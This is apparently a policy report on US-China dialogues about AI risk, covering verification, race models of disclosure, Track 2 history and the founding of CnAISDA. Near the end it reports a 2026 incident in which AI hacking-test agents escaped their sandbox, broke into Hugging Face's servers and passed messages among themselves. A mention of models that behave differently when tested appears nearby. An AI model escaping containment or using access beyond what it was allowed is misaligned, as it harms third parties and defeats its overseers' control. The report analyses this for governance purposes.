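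Verification here means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The inspector doesn't need to learn anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

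Protocols are written procedures and standards, and they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, a common definition of an "AI incident" would help the officials who still have to decide when to use the incident channel. The main difficulty is political, because states and companies try to shape international standards to their own advantage.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a harmful system. Sharing evaluation methods is a problem because the best tests try to draw out a model's full abilities, and the techniques they use can also improve models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Tests for false or biased content are less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues claim only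 that verification and protocols carry less risk, not that they would do the most good.

A topic that is safe to discuss is of little use if one side has no interest in it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, written by government bodies, companies and legal experts. They read them in the original languages, labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed, and rated how closely the two countries agreed.

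| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

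The strongest agreement is on fairly ordinary problems. Both countries mention chemical and biological weapons, but they approach them differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a heading that also covers gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet would. The overlap on disclosure is weak, but that category probably concerns what developers tell regulators and users more than what governments tell each other.

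These results are also dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American evidence came from a Biden executive order that the government has since rescinded. Still, a shared method for testing reliability would rate well by the criteria of both studies. Each country wants reliable systems, and experts could agree on the method without describing an unreleased model. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks matter more to the two governments now, but are much harder to share.

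### Does disclosure speed up a race?

If a country learned how capable its rival's AI was, it might relax or race harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice, in which several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

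Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does. At an enmity of 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own safety level.

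Take two developers with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Developer A happens to have a capability of 1.5, and B has 1.2.

- If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.
- If each knows only its own capability, each has to balance the chance of winning against the chance that its AI works. The best choice turns out to be a safety level of half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% risk of disaster.
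- If both capabilities are public, B has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.2. A can match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The risk rises to 70%.

The outcome is very different if the two capabilities are far apart, say 1.8 for A and 0.5 for B. When both are public, A knows it would win even with complete safety. If A knew only its own capability, it would give up a little safety in case B was close behind.

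| Capabilities of A and B | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

On average, publicity makes this race more dangerous, because the close contests outweigh the lopsided ones. Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the more the teams know, the greater the danger, but their formulas show that this isn't always true. If both enmity and the maximum capability are 0.5, the average risk is 50% when nobody knows anything, 78% when each team knows only its own capability, and 67% when both capabilities are public. Ignorance is still safest, but diplomacy can't stop companies from knowing what they have built, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and public knowledge is safer in this case.

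### When a small lead decides the outcome

In that model the developer with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to states and add luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Two states with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If one of them gives up 0.3 of its safety to gain 0.3 in score, its chance rises to only 57% when m is 1, but to 95% when m is 10. In the first race it has taken on a lot of danger for very little. In the second it has almost bought victory.

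Disclosure does not always make things worse, because it has two effects. States that find they are far apart in the race compete less, while states that find they are close are tempted to cut corners. When m is high, that temptation is very strong, and the harm from close races outweighs the benefit of less competition between distant rivals. As m falls, close rivals quickly become more careful because recklessness no longer gains them much.

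Under private knowledge, a state that knows it has little capability takes large risks in the hope of beating an opponent whose capability it cannot see, and it becomes careful more slowly as m falls. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

The Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate disclosure might have prevented that buildup. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, a genuine demonstration by a close rival, made Washington hurry its own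 space programme. These cases show that the logic is plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model, so they are a weak test of it.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Chinese developers have often matched American models within months, which suggests that a small lead decides little. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei argues, a small lead could grow until the other side cannot catch up. Disclosure would then be most dangerous when governments most wanted to know how far ahead their rival was. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states act on what they believe about m, so exaggerated talk of an imminent breakthrough can make them race more recklessly.

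### Where the models may be wrong

Guest and Williams doubt that a developer behaves like a single player maximising its expected gains. A government contains trade officials, generals and scientists who want different things, and a company's staff may refuse to cut corners even when its directors want to. Both models also treat a state's or developer's capability as fixed and assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In their basic versions, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, although a developer in second place can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included the loser's choices, the modelled race became more dangerous.

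The models also assume that information is complete and true, whereas participants in an unofficial meeting get hints. Someone may allude to a secret project with supposedly astonishing abilities, and nobody in the room can check the claim. Guest and Williams suspect that security agencies tend to assume the worst about a rival, in which case accurate information would usually calm them. But they also note that governments seemed surprised by how good ChatGPT was, so agencies can underestimate AI too. They suggest debriefing participants after a dialogue to find out whether anyone got a distorted impression.

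AI developers choose what to reveal, and a safety warning can give away more than they intended. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and helped defenders repair the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that competitors also learned from the announcement what Anthropic could build, though one cannot tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its plans in response.

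In Ding's model, a laboratory can publish proof of a danger so that others can defend themselves. Its rival then has to guess whether the laboratory is far advanced and decide whether to speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often than less advanced ones.

Suppose that advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous discoveries and lose twice as much as others when a rival speeds up. With one set of values for the other quantities, Ding's formulas give reporting rates of 10% for advanced laboratories and 15% for the others. The rival speeds up after a quarter of these warnings. If a government then doubles the benefit of reporting, the rates rise to 20% and 30%, which doubles the number of warnings. But the rival now speeds up after half of them, so it speeds up four times as often.

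Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to report is to prevent one that would harm it too, even though some warnings make the rival hurry. Adding a confidential channel also makes the rival less likely to react to each public warning. That second finding may not apply to the US-China incident channel, because the rival's government receives the message there.

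### The case for reciprocal disclosure

Some writers want governments to share much more with each other. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worries that governments may one day want to stop a dangerous AI project but no longer be able to. He proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and regular updates on what their unreleased models can do. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. The exchange would also help prepare for inspections, which both would need before they agreed to restrain themselves.

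*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar exchange as an early stage of a longer plan. The exchange is meant to keep a government from mistaking a sudden advance in AI for preparations to attack. Other countries could later join by reporting in the same format.

Here, governments would choose what to reveal and would get something in return, unlike with the leaks that worry Guest and Williams. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept anything comparable for AI today, but might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

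Barnett wants the two governments to know enough to stop together. The race models seem to count against him, since updates on unreleased AI models would make private knowledge public, possibly when the two countries were close in the race. But in those race models, the players learn each other's strength and then race. The models leave out agreements, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and information can also let each side hold back on the condition that the other does too.

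A bargain might also give the weaker side something besides information. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes. The leader would also have to deliberately accept some proliferation, which is hard to imagine while Washington is tightening its controls on chips.

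Another difficulty with Barnett's argument is that he accepts a country might, in extreme cases, have to use military force to disrupt a rival's AI project. A government that takes this seriously has good reason not to tell its rivals where its data centres are. Many of the largest are probably visible from space anyway, so declaring them would reveal little. The main problem is secret military sites, which neither country is likely to declare.

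Governments would also have to learn more from their own companies first. Barnett recommends requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protecting employees who speak out. Without such rules, he warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Of the two things he wants governments to exchange, the locations of data centres would be much easier to check. Satellite images, power supplies and chip sales records can all help confirm a list of sites, but they cannot show whether the best model inside is the one the other government has declared.

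## How ideas pass between unofficial and official talks

Barnett's proposed exchange of data-centre locations will not happen unless officials adopt it, like nearly everything experts propose in unofficial dialogues. Such proposals reach officials by several routes, and officials also send ideas to the unofficial talks. Outsiders can rarely observe this. An idea in a scholar's article may resemble one in a later government statement, but the order alone doesn't show that officials took it from the article.

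### From experts to officials

The simplest route is a written report. Brookings and CISS both send one to their governments after a round of talks, but the conveners decide what goes in, and a busy official may read only the first page. An official who attends as an observer hears the whole exchange, including the hesitations that a summary leaves out, but other participants may speak less freely in front of the observer.

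Ideas also travel when people change jobs. Two of the Americans at the first Dartmouth meeting joined Kennedy's White House within months, taking whatever they had learned from the Soviet guests. People who leave government also take knowledge with them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in Geneva in 2024. A year later Chhabra testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. Former officials know which office handles a question and what it has already rejected. This knowledge becomes outdated after a few years, or sooner if a new president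 replaces the staff.

Because unofficial talks are deniable, officials can use them to test a proposal at little risk. A scholar suggests it, the scholars on the other side react, and both ministries learn of the reaction without either having made an offer. But deniability also means that a government can later disregard its own scholars' support for a proposal.

Shared vocabulary takes the longest to have an effect. When the governments were preparing for Geneva, Xiao and Zhu put clarifying key terms first among the long-term tasks that unofficial groups could do for them. They also suggested using public information to place real weapons on a scale of autonomy and intelligence. With such a scale, negotiators can start by debating where to set limits.

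### From officials to experts

Officials sometimes use unofficial dialogues to ask questions they cannot ask directly. After Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cut off several military channels that the White House wanted to restore. Beran, who was in charge of China policy at the time, told NPR that her side "floated some ideas" in Track 2 dialogues about how military talks might resume, at what level and on what subjects. It then took the ideas "back into the formal channels" and negotiated there. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore the talks. Because of Beran's role, her account is stronger evidence than a scholar's guess about what officials did with his memo. But it is still one side's recollection, and the Chinese may have wanted the channels back for their own reasons.

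Governments can steer an agenda less openly. Chinese ministries commission research from the same institutes that send people to the talks, and American officials brief participants before they travel. A participant who has just heard the Pentagon's concerns will probably raise them, even if nobody asked him to.

Governments can also decide who attends unofficial talks. The Soviet authorities chose which of their scientists could attend Pugwash, and Chinese scientists stayed away for most of the 1960s and 1970s. Chinese institutes still need official approval to host foreigners, and an American consulate can keep a Chinese expert out by refusing a visa. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its staff's participation in think-tank events while it reviewed the practice. The suspension was aimed mainly at public conferences, but an officer who wanted to observe an unofficial dialogue would presumably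 have needed an exception. The other side may read an expert's absence as a signal from their government, but this is unreliable because the expert may just be ill.

### Pugwash and missile defences

The best-known case of scientists influencing an arms treaty took eight years. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such systems were dangerous, although most people thought them harmless because they would only destroy weapons. The two men said that if one country could stop some of its rival's missiles, the rival would build more to be sure of getting through, leaving both countries poorer and no safer. Ruina had until recently run the Pentagon agency that researched missile defence, so he knew how easily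 an attacker could overwhelm it.

The Soviet scientists disagreed, and so did their government. When President Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Meanwhile the chemist Paul Doty of Harvard had set up a smaller American-Soviet study group that repeatedly discussed the subject, and several Soviet members changed their minds. In June 1968 Moscow announced that it was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. Official talks opened in November 1969. Henry Kissinger, who had attended Pugwash meetings as a professor, oversaw them from the White House. On 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site.

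This case involved several of the routes. Soviet academicians had access to their leaders, an American participant entered office, and by 1969 both sides knew the argument. But the Soviet government also had other reasons to change its mind. Its system was expensive and worked badly, and the United States had begun to build one that might work better. Pugwash probably explains why Soviet officials understood the American case so well by the time they had reason to accept it.

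### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

Civil war broke out in Tajikistan in 1992, soon after the country became independent of the Soviet Union. American and Russian members of a Dartmouth Conference task force, led on the American side by the former diplomat Harold Saunders, decided to see whether the methods they had used with each other would work with the Tajiks. From 1993 they took turns chairing talks between people from the warring factions, most of whom took part as private citizens. The group issued its first joint memorandum in March 1994, and official negotiations under the United Nations opened the next month.

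A month is too short for the memorandum itself to have brought about the negotiations, and UN and Russian diplomats were already pressing both sides to meet. The Dialogue's earlier sessions may have mattered more. Saunders later recounted a Tajik official's remark that after six meetings nobody could credibly claim that negotiation was impossible. Some participants also joined the official delegations, so they already knew their opponents.

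The Dialogue continued alongside the negotiations and discussed issues that the negotiators found difficult. In May 1996 its members wrote that the main obstacle to peace was the lack of an understanding on how the country's regions should share power. The factions signed a peace agreement in June 1997. Observers agree that the Dialogue helped but disagree about how much.

Both precedents had an advantage that AI talks often lack. In Tajikistan, the participants belonged to the factions that were fighting. In the missile case, the governments owned the weapons, so an expert who persuaded the right minister had persuaded the party that could act.

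### Where the nuclear statement came from

Advocates of Track 2 talks on AI most often cite the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, the retired general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject in Track 2. The sequence of events is less clear than his account suggests.

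| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings and CISS begin their dialogue | Unofficial experts |
| December 2021 | China tells a UN arms conference that AI weapons should stay under human control | Chinese government |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon promises to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons | US government |
| November 2023 | The White House wants to discuss AI in nuclear command with China, experts say | US government |
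| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report that both unofficial teams favour human control | Unofficial experts |
| May 2024 | A State Department official publicly asks China and Russia to match the American promise | US government |
| July 2024 | China suspends official arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan | Chinese government |
| October 2024 | The White House forbids its agencies to let AI replace the human in nuclear decisions | US government |
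| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi issue their statement | Both governments |

The published documents show that the unofficial teams held the view at least seven months before the leaders endorsed it, but that it was American policy well before the teams announced it. Kahl was running policy at the Pentagon when it made its promise in 2022. He then left, took over the American team, and reported that Chinese experts agreed. So on the American side, the idea had passed from the government to the dialogue, which could add evidence about Chinese views.

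The White House account of the Lima meeting, reprinted in Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen*, does not mention scholars. It presents the leaders' general agreement on AI safety as building on "a candid and constructive dialogue" and on each country's support for the other's UN resolution on AI. The sentence on nuclear weapons follows, with no explanation of where it came from. Governments seldom thank think tanks in such texts, so the omission is only weak evidence against Track 2 influence.

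#### What the participants claim

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes that the sentence took more than a year of official negotiation. The Chinese were sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so accepting it meant China had to break with its most important partner. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments. He doesn't credit them with the sentence and, like Shanahan, gives the credit to the kind of work he did himself.

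Hass and Kahl claimed less than Shanahan does, writing only of helping the governments towards direct talks in their April 2024 article for Brookings. That help would have been useful groundwork for the statement even if no sentence from their notes entered an official draft.

If the negotiation took more than a year, as Sullivan's dates suggest, it began before the Woodside summit or at about the same time. That fits what Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said just before Woodside, that the White House was interested in "engaging China" on limiting AI in nuclear command. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) also reports high hopes for some kind of joint statement at the summit, but the summit produced none on nuclear weapons. On this timing, Hass and Kahl's article cannot have started the official effort, though the private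 reports from their first four years might have encouraged it.

One piece of evidence suggests that the unofficial experts knew little about the negotiation. In late April 2024, Xiao and Zhu judged official talks on military AI unlikely because of the coming American election. By Sullivan's account, those talks had already been going on for months. Either the two scholars did not know about them, although their centre reported to Chinese ministries, or they knew and kept quiet. If they did not know, the government was receiving the centre's reports but telling it little in return.

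The outcome surprised others too. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* took Sullivan's briefing to reporters as a sign that the two countries had held much deeper nuclear talks than outsiders knew. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

#### What might have happened anyway

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country gave anything up, because each already thought it wise to keep humans in control and they negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". An unnamed expert made much the same point to Breaking Defense a year earlier, saying that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. If they are right, the two countries didn't need scholars' help to reach the statement.

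But NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. China may have found the substance easy to accept but hard to state beside an American president. Track 2 talks could help with the substance by showing American officials that Chinese experts saw no trap in the idea, but they could do nothing about Russia, Taiwan or the election. Biden had two months left in office, which gave both sides a reason to finish.

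The unofficial talks most likely made American officials more confident that China could accept such a sentence. The statement would probably have come without the talks, though perhaps later. A Chinese ministry paper citing a CISS report would be good evidence that the talks played a larger role, but neither government has published its files.

### How Chinese scientists helped to found CnAISDA

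Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. These are government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts who were active abroad and well connected at home.

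| Person | In international talks | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founded IDAIS | Turing Award winner; received a public letter of praise from Xi |
| Xue Lan | Signed two of the first three IDAIS statements | Adviser to the State Council; chaired the body behind China's 2021 AI ethics norms |
| Fu Ying | Led the first rounds with Brookings | Former vice foreign minister |
| Zeng Yi | Signed the Ditchley statement; briefed the UN Security Council | Member of a national committee on AI governance |

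They were concerned about AI safety before these meetings, and the ethics norms of 2021 already required that AI always remain under human control. But they found a model for an institution abroad. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Ditchley statement with several of them, raised the subject of such an institution, and Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of having their own. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, though it did not specify which dangers it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that gave the institute a name close to its final one.

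CnAISDA's founders linked existing universities, state-backed laboratories and institutes under the industry ministry in a network instead of creating a single new agency, which spared the government from choosing among them. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main task was to represent China abroad, and it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

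The document that the founders presented in Paris uses some of the scientists' vocabulary. Both the English and Chinese versions call for scientific consensus on "red lines", the subject of the Beijing statement of March 2024. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds", which the Venice signatories proposed that September, for systems that might cause catastrophe. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems. Thresholds are the part a regulator could enforce, so their omission from the version that Chinese officials would read may have been deliberate.

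Singer and colleagues base their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It is the fullest account available, but people who helped found an institute are likely to overstate their role. Singer also convenes unofficial talks, so he has some incentive to think they matter. He and his colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, but they could not establish which ministry, if any, is behind it.

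By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had AI safety institutes, and China would probably have wanted one by then regardless of what its scientists had signed. The official summit at Bletchley, which the Chinese government attended, may also have done more than any IDAIS meeting to make AI safety respectable in Beijing. The scientists' influence is easier to see in who leads the Chinese institute and in its attention to catastrophic risk. The French and Indian institutes founded at about the same time had largely dropped that focus.

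It is harder to tell whether they have changed policy inside China. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a possible sign of the group's influence. The timing is consistent with that, but the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that January had given the leadership other reasons to study AI.

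### Where the passage breaks

Chinese experts built CnAISDA to talk to foreign institutes just as the most important of these, its American counterpart, was losing interest. The US institute's founding director resigned within weeks of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department had also put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of CnAISDA's members, on its Entity List.

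Participants in unofficial talks generally lose influence when the administration changes. Kahl and Sullivan could once telephone the people in charge, but under Trump they are critics from the previous government, and their support may even count against an idea. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI, told NPR that such talks need some support from both governments to work and could not fill what he called a vacuum of leadership.

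Officials may also see an unofficial group as a rival. A foreign government that dislikes an American offer can ask former officials whether a later administration would offer more. In 2019 Trump accused John Kerry, Obama's last secretary of state, of breaking the Logan Act by talking to Iranian officials after leaving office. Nobody prosecuted Kerry, but the episode shows why a cautious ministry may prefer to keep former officials at a distance. Edelman responds to this concern on the Brookings podcast by saying that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1 and can only hope to contribute better ideas.

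#### The move to economic officials

Ideas can also fail to reach the official talks when the experts' contacts are in one ministry and another runs them. The Brookings and CISS teams built their contacts around the Pentagon, the National Security Council, the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the Chinese military. In 2026, responsibility for the AI talks went to Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team.

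The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is the clearest sign of damage. The unofficial teams had spent years on what human control means, and the American glossary carefully defines it in three parts. But Bessent described the understanding in three incompatible ways in one interview. A Pentagon lawyer, or anyone who had attended a round of the dialogue, would probably have caught the problem. However, Bessent was speaking on television, and the two governments may have a more exact, unpublished text.

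The proposed incident channel is some evidence that the official and unofficial talks are not completely disconnected. In May 2026 Xiao Qian recommended "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted incident reporting and crisis communication, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent proposed such a channel four months later. No public record connects the two, and hotlines and shared incident reports were already suggested at a workshop that OpenAI and Berkeley held in 2023. But Chinese officials had heard the idea from their own experts before they heard it from an American official, which may have made it easier to accept.

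The change has probably also favoured other unofficial groups. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs the dialogue on the digital economy, and CSIS has its economic dialogue. ChinaTechNews reported that Bessent chose the National Committee's members as the audience for his November speech on AI. On the Chinese side, a CnAISDA member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has taken part in unofficial talks on the digital economy. These groups know the officials now in charge, but they have spent less time on runaway agents or nuclear command.

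Some experts have adapted by making their proposals publicly. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan suggested that the governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and settle detailed duties later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported both ideas to Chinese readers three days later. Officials in the Treasury or the trade ministry could then read the proposals regardless of which think tanks they knew, but publication also meant that the proposals were no longer deniable.

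As a more direct remedy, MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send technical experts from the relevant agencies along with their senior officials, because the Geneva meeting drifted into politics when American specialists faced Chinese diplomats. If Bessent and He brought such experts, some people in the official talks would already know the unofficial groups' work on testing and nuclear command.

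## Whether the talks reduce misunderstanding

People who convene talks on AI usually say that the talks prevent misunderstandings. A claim so broadly stated is hard to test, because governments can misunderstand each other in several ways, and a meeting that corrects one kind of misunderstanding may not correct the others. Governments can use the same word in different senses, misjudge what the other side intends or what its AI can do, or misread a particular event, such as a cyberattack.

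### Words, intentions, capabilities and events

Misunderstandings about terms are the easiest to correct, and unofficial experts have the time to correct them. The evidence that talks help is also strongest here, since anyone can compare the glossaries that Brookings and CISS published and see which terms a reader would have misunderstood. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) credits unofficial talks with clarifying terms. But only officials can write a shared definition into an agreement, and there is little sign that they have used the experts' definitions.

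Using different words does no harm if both sides know about the difference. The negotiators of the September texts presumably know how "SI" and "AI" differ, but other people may not. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the incident channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's "superintelligence models". An engineer who took "superintelligence" in its usual sense might conclude that the channel covers hardly any model in use today.

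Misunderstandings about intentions are harder to clear up. At Woodside in 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended the Geneva meeting six months later recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Americans could not tell from one official meeting whether this was a settled view, a bargaining position, or the opinion of diplomats who had not thought much about the subject. Unofficial groups are better at finding this out because the same people meet again and can ask.

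The evidence that the talks reduce misunderstanding comes mostly from participants. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman thought it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving too fast for their own government to keep up. An article from CISS says that, behind the headlines about competition, experts from the two countries are still talking seriously about AI risks. *Ahead of Beijing*, by former US national security officials Kelly and Beall, describes quiet work in Shanghai and Beijing on how AI might escape human control, which they consider the kind of foundation serious dialogue needs. All these people have an interest in thinking their meetings worthwhile. A scholar can also be sincere about the risks but wrong about what his country's generals intend.

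Talks are least useful for correcting mistaken beliefs about capabilities, because so much about unreleased models is secret. Officials could exchange this information, but judging by the race models, that might make a close contest more dangerous. Each side learns more from other sources. Anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, and in 1961 satellite photographs ended American fears of a large Soviet lead in missiles.

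Only governments can correct a misreading of an event with any authority, and they have to do it quickly. Even then, the message may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia through official channels weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

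### A break-in that nobody ordered

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how long it can take to understand an event involving AI agents. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that both companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, were American, although the defenders used a Chinese open model. The dates of the real incident give a fair idea of what each government would have known if the victim had been a similar company in China.

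OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The one that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they began to find ways out on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they entered the computers that run Hugging Face's service on Saturday, 11 July. The company cut them off on Monday, 13 July.

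Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Neither company knew about the intrusion an hour after the agents got in, and probably not even a day after. If the table counted from the break-in, both governments would know nothing at either of those points. It therefore counts from when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, taken here as Monday 13 July.

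| Time since the victim noticed | What Beijing could know | What Washington could know |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Someone has broken into a Chinese company, if the company has told a ministry yet | Nothing |
| One day | The intruder is probably a large group of AI agents; nobody knows whose, or which model they run on | Nothing from the developer, which has not noticed |
| One week | The logs contain the name of a server belonging to an American developer | The developer has found that its agents were responsible |
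| Six weeks | Outside investigators have published an account of what the agents were doing | The same |

After a day the Chinese government would have had a fairly good description of the attack but would not have known who was behind it. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, and wrote that this took hours instead of days. It reported the break-in to the police. Three days after cutting the agents off, it still did not know what model they ran on. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about something else the agents were doing, and on 20 July staff connected the agents to the break-in.

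The Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to the American company before the company itself knew. Hugging Face had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own evidence. Beijing would then have correctly identified the source of the attack but wrongly assumed that someone had intended it. If Chinese officials had asked Washington, American officials could truthfully have said they knew nothing, but they would have given the same answer if they were guilty.

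Some OpenAI staff had earlier signs. On 27 June, the company's responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and found agents leaving each other messages, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The managers responsible for detecting incidents did not understand what the messages meant. If the company had said it knew nothing, that would have been true of those managers but not of the responders. A rival government that later read about the June findings would have had reason to doubt the rest of the company's statement too.

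#### What a warning would add

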